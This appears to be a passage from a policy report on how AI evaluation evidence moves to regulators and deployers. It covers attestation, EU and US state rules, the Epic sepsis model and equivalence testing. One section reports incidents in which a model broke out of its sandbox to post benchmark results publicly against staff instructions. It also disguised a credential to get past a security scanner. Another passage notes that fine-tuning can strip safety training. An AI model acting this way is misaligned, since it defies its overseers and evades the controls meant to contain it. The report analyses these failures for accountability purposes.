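For the cyber claim, an enclave or a proof could establish that the model solved 12 of the 40 tasks. People would still have to judge whether the tasks were a good test of the danger.

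Keeping test questions secret can make a bad test harder to notice. Chouldechova and colleagues could read a set of requests labelled harmful, and so found that some were harmless. A developer has a strong motive to find such errors but cannot look for them in a test it never sees. The developer also can't easily fix a failure unless the evaluator describes it. It would be sensible for independent reviewers to examine the questions in confidence before the enclave runs them.

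Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' information and tells each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on whom to trust. *Auditor in a box* proposes replacing the intermediary with an open-source language model inside an enclave. An outside auditor could use it to repeatedly check a company's internal practices, and both sides could verify which model did the checking. Both would still have to trust the model's judgement, and the government institutes found that models used as graders often disagreed with people.

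### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A developer could put a cautious version of its model in the enclave and sell a different one, and the attestation and score would still be genuine. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators and customers compare versions without revealing how the developer built them. That would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could attach the same identifier to two models.

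A fingerprint computed from the weights inside the enclave would be harder to fake. Customers could use it only if the developer also ran the commercial service in enclaves and let them check the attestations. Each update to the model would need a new fingerprint. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in secure hardware and lets users verify that the model they are using complies.

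The developer could also include its own instructions and filters in the software that the enclave measures, but the attestation would not cover tools that a customer added later.

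## Passing evidence to regulators and deployers

An attestation can establish which model an evaluator tested. A regulator, or a deployer such as a hospital, still has to decide how far to rely on the result, usually with much less information than the evaluator had. Regulators mostly receive summaries written by the developer. Deployers receive general documents about the model, then add their own instructions, tools and users, so the model runs under different conditions from those tested.

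### What developers owe regulators

The European Union has an AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and six American companies have signed an accord with the White House.

| Regime | What the developer must produce | Who sees it | Must anyone rerun a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model evaluations, technical documents and, under the code, a safety report on each model | The European Commission's AI Office | No, but the code normally requires independent evaluation, and the AI Office can run tests |
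| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, risk summaries at each release, and regular summaries about internal use | The public; state officials for internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | The public; state officials for internal use | No |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Nearly the same, plus an independent audit every year | The auditor in full; the public and state officials with redactions | No, though an auditor could |
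| California SB 813, with rules due by January 2028 | Nothing, because its audits are voluntary | The state sees the auditor's methods | No |
| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, and an outside assessment of them | A committee of the company's board | No |

The EU requires the most evidence about each model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. A developer can show compliance by following the code of practice, which requires it to send the AI Office a report on each new model. The report must justify accepting the remaining risk, state the safety margins, and describe what would invalidate that justification.

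According to MINT Research, the code also obliges signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The larger gap is in timing, since Huijts, a lawyer who has analysed the Act, argues that it generally does not cover internal research models or tests done before a product reaches the market.

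American state laws do cover internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities and responds to them. When the developer releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally and send the summary to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

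The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same plan. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires them to describe their frameworks "in detail". The requirement for detail matters because developers in both states choose their own thresholds and can face a penalty for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer that promises less has a lower risk of being penalized.

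Neither California's law nor New York's requires the records needed to trace a test score, such as the exact checkpoint, the harness and the logs. A developer could comply by writing that it tested its model on 40 hacking tasks and found it below its threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original New York bill would have required outside auditors to verify compliance and that a California working group had recommended audits, but neither final law included an audit requirement.

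### Audits in Illinois and California

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the annual audit as the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315), the developer pays for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes, but the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking.

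The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with lax thresholds could follow them faithfully and pass. However, the same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could give the auditor a reason to examine the tests behind those statements and perhaps rerun some. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

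Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to state officials. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare summaries from different companies, but only on the details they include.

California's 2026 law is weaker. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 how to designate expert auditors, but no company has to hire one. Designated auditors report to the state each year on their standards, methods and funding, but not on their findings. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

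BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed late amendments that made the audits voluntary and removed a plan for the state to develop minimum standards. It argued that companies can be accountable through their own impact assessments and risk management. Those tools can find problems, but they do not help a reader who doubts the company's account.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the findings.

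The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, under which an outside assessor has to judge whether the controls "are operating as intended". A weak control can operate as intended, so a favourable assessment would be little evidence of how much risk remains. The accord also names no common auditor or single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

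In early December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on the first date will start work before it has a shared standard to apply, and how useful its reports are will depend largely on what those standards contain.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that mostly approves of the accord, points out that the text does not specify which agency would decide whether a control is "robust", or whether a favourable audit protects a company from legal action. The accord would not bind a new developer that never signed it. Washington also has a separate framework for reviewing frontier models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government had not published it, so outsiders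 cannot compare it with the state or European rules.

### Safety cases and numerical limits

None of these regimes requires a full safety case or sets a maximum probability of harm. The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case, because a developer has to justify its decision to proceed and identify what would undermine that justification. The developer could do this with a safety case or a looser written argument, and the code accepts risk estimates in words or numbers.

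The numbers in the laws determine only which companies are covered and which harms count. All three states define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The laws apply to any such risk that is "foreseeable and material". A developer that put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could not tell from the text whether that was too high, but could if the laws stated a limit, as the sketch by Buhl and colleagues does.

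### When one authority accepts another's evidence

A developer that operates in several places would like to prove its safety only once. The three states allow this to a limited extent. California and New York can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows those rules then meets the state's reporting requirement, though New York still requires a copy of each report.

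Illinois can go further and accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the whole Act, but only if that rule also requires equivalent independent audits and incident reporting. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because its published terms don't require developers to report incidents. In each state, a developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law.

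No state currently accepts compliance with European rules in place of compliance with its own. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have let a developer comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This bill is separate from the one that became the state's audit law.

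These provisions concern compliance with rules, and none obliges a regulator to accept a test score from another country. Regulators have good reason to be cautious about doing so, since Canada and France reported different pass rates for the same model in English in the government institutes' joint exercise. Two regulators would have to agree on the model version, the harness and the grading rules before one could adopt the other's score.

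In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would cooperate with partners such as Britain and Canada on evaluating models, according to Mondaq. The same article notes that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI for testing before release, a first for a major model. Britain therefore could not have shared a pre-release result for that model with other countries, whatever agreements it had with them.

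### What a deployer changes

A developer's published failure rate is an average over the requests in its test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 5% of questions about drug doses and 0.1% of everything else. If 1% of the test requests concern doses, the average is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.15%

In a hospital where 40% of requests concern doses, it is

0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

The hospital's failure rate is about 14 times the published one, although the model has not changed. If a developer published its failure rates by type of request, each deployer could calculate the overall rate for its own mix of requests.

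The sum no longer works once the deployer alters the system, because the failure rates within each type may change too. A hospital might write a system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model to answer briefly and leave out warnings. It might also connect the model to its prescribing software, so that a wrong dose a doctor would once have read and rejected could become an order. Small differences can matter even when the developer knows the product well, as the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for its own models showed.

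A deployer that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own examples, can weaken the model's safeguards unintentionally. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that 10 harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undo much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless training data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though to a lesser degree. Those models are out of date, and the size of the effect may be different today. Even so, a deployer has no reason to assume that a refusal rate measured before fine-tuning applies afterwards.

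### The documents deployers receive

In the EU, deployers who build a general-purpose model into their own systems have a right to information about it. The developer must describe the tasks the model suits, its acceptable uses, the formats it handles, the tools needed to integrate it and the kinds of data used to train it. But the AI Act's detailed list for these deployers leaves out the developer's evaluation results, which are on a separate list of documents for the AI Office. A hospital in France may therefore not know how often a model failed its safety tests unless the developer publishes that information.

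In the United States, deployers can read the same public reports as everyone else. These reports must list the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, and include summaries of catastrophic risk. A hospital or bank mostly worries about smaller harms, such as a wrong dose or a leaked account number, which the summaries do not have to cover.

Contracts can fill some of the gap. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies that use these models to review their agreements with developers for safety and reporting duties. He also suggests limiting an AI system's permissions and keeping a way to switch off its autonomous functions. Those precautions are sensible partly because they still help if the developer's test results do not apply.

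A deployer most needs a scope statement for the tested system, so that it can list how its own version differs. Neither the EU nor the states require such a statement.

### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI had better information than any customer could get, but its tests still missed failures that appeared when its own staff used a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the model, which could work on one problem for very long periods. It often kept looking for a way around the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, where earlier models usually stopped trying.

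In one case, OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on the website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but competitors had already seen the method and used it in later record-breaking entries.

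In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised a credential to get past it. The model described its actions openly, both to the user and in its written reasoning. The company's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model forgot instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then replayed a small number of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that those they missed were all low-severity. OpenAI restored limited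 access several weeks before it published the account, and had seen no serious circumvention by then.

The failures that occurred are good evidence that the earlier tests were inadequate, but the evidence that the repair works is weaker. OpenAI gives no detection rate, it judged the severity itself, and it checked the safeguards against the kind of incident it had designed them for, which is an easier test than a different kind of failure would be.

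In this case, OpenAI could read the model's reasoning, pause the model, retrain it and restore it, but an ordinary deployer, such as a bank, that found the same behaviour could only switch the model off and complain. The state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report either failure, because they count an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury, a realised catastrophe, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk.

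### The Epic sepsis model

The best-measured case of results failing to transfer is older and comes from medicine. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, sold them a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

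They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model behaved as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
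| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it. The 12% depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model:

share of alerts that are right = (catch rate × sepsis rate) ÷ (catch rate × sepsis rate + false alarm rate × (1 − sepsis rate))

In Michigan, the catch rate was 33%, the false alarm rate 17% and the sepsis rate 6.6%, so 12% of alerts were correct. On a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same catch rate and false alarm rate would make about 4% of alerts correct. Nurses there would investigate roughly 26 alerts to find one case, compared with eight in Michigan.

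The two teams had also identified sepsis differently. Epic had relied partly on billing codes and doctors' actions, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected an infection. Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If that is right, a hospital could not rely on Epic's figures without first tuning the model itself.

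Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found support for the concern about timing when they tested the model on more Michigan patients. It scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did about as well as chance.

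Epic overhauled the model in 2022, as the health news site STAT reported at the time. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins and the data the model uses, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe the newer version. But the new advice moves part of the validation from the developer to each hospital, and a model trained on local records differs from site to site.

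### How evidence could travel

A deployer that wants to reuse a developer's result has to show that the model does about as well in the deployer's setting. Finding "no significant difference" does not show this. Suppose the model fails on 5 of 100 requests in the developer's test and on 12 of 100 in a hospital's. The difference is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A careless reader might conclude that the result had transferred, even though the observed failure rate had more than doubled.

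An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The two sides first agree on the largest difference they could tolerate, called the margin. The result transfers only if the data rule out a larger one. Drug regulators use this method for generic medicines, which a company can sell without repeating the original trials if the body absorbs them almost as it absorbs the original. For a safety test, only a worse result matters, so the requests needed in each setting are

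*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the failure rate and *d* the margin. The first two numbers set a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a model that is worse by the whole margin, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally good. With a failure rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, *n* is about 1,470. Halving the margin to 1 point raises it to about 5,900. The statistics can't supply the margin itself, because someone has to decide how much extra failure patients should bear.

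Local validation means testing the model on the deployer's own cases before anyone acts on its output. A hospital could run a sepsis model silently and compare its scores with what later happened to the patients. To measure a catch rate of 33% to within 5 points either way, it would need about 340 patients with sepsis. At Michigan's rates, that would take about 5,100 hospital stays, or about six weeks. A hospital with 5,000 stays a year would need about a year, and the supplier might have replaced the model by then.

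Evidence also has to flow back to the developer after release, since some failures appear only in use. The state laws provide only limited means for this. Developers report critical incidents to the state, and members of the public can too, but deployers have no duty to tell the developer anything. A report has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. It does not have to identify the model version, the tools attached to the model or how many people were using it. Without these details, nobody can link an incident to a particular claim in a safety case or calculate an incident rate, as outsiders can for Waymo using its published mileage.

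California, New York and Illinois will publish incident data only as anonymised totals, beginning in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. A hospital would not learn from these totals that its own supplier's model had failed elsewhere. Developers and deployers could agree by contract to share more useful incident reports, each giving the model version, the set-up and the amount of use.

Developers would also take more care with their claims if they were penalized for wrong ones. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company these laws treat as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. In each state, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and it does not compensate a deployer who relied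 on the statement. Cato adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against companies that break the public promises they made in the accord.

Under California's 2026 law, an auditor's assessment of an AI system to a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from that system but does not settle the case. The unpassed Illinois bill would have protected developers far more. As introduced, it shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have kept that protection even if its published claims were carelessly wrong.

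A contract can divide responsibility more precisely. The developer could warrant a failure rate for one named version within a stated scope and promise to announce changes, while the deployer would be responsible for its own prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They would need to decide in advance how to test the warranty, and an equivalence test with an agreed margin would be enough. Developers may well refuse such terms, and a small clinic has little power to insist on them.

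### Objections about cost and confidentiality

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost about 0.1% of revenue for a company that only just falls under the state laws. Duplicate audits could raise the total, and California's 2026 law is meant to limit them by letting developers reuse reports written for similar rules. But that clause refers to a section mostly about how the state designates auditors, so it is unclear how much repeated work developers would avoid.

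A hospital that needs a year of records to check one model cannot repeat the work for every update, and most deployers have no one on staff who could design the test. Hospitals could share the work by pooling their results. This works best when they all use the same version of a model with the same settings, which is impossible if they follow advice to train the model separately at each site.

Confidentiality limits the exchange of evidence in both directions. All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the originals for five years. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests. These protections make it easier for developers to be frank with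 the state, but they leave deployers with the least information.

A hospital may also be unable to send the developer the conversation that best explains a failure, because it may contain a patient's history. The hospital could instead describe the failure in general terms, or reproduce it with invented details and send that conversation with the model's identifier. The reproduction also gives the developer a test to run on the model's next version.
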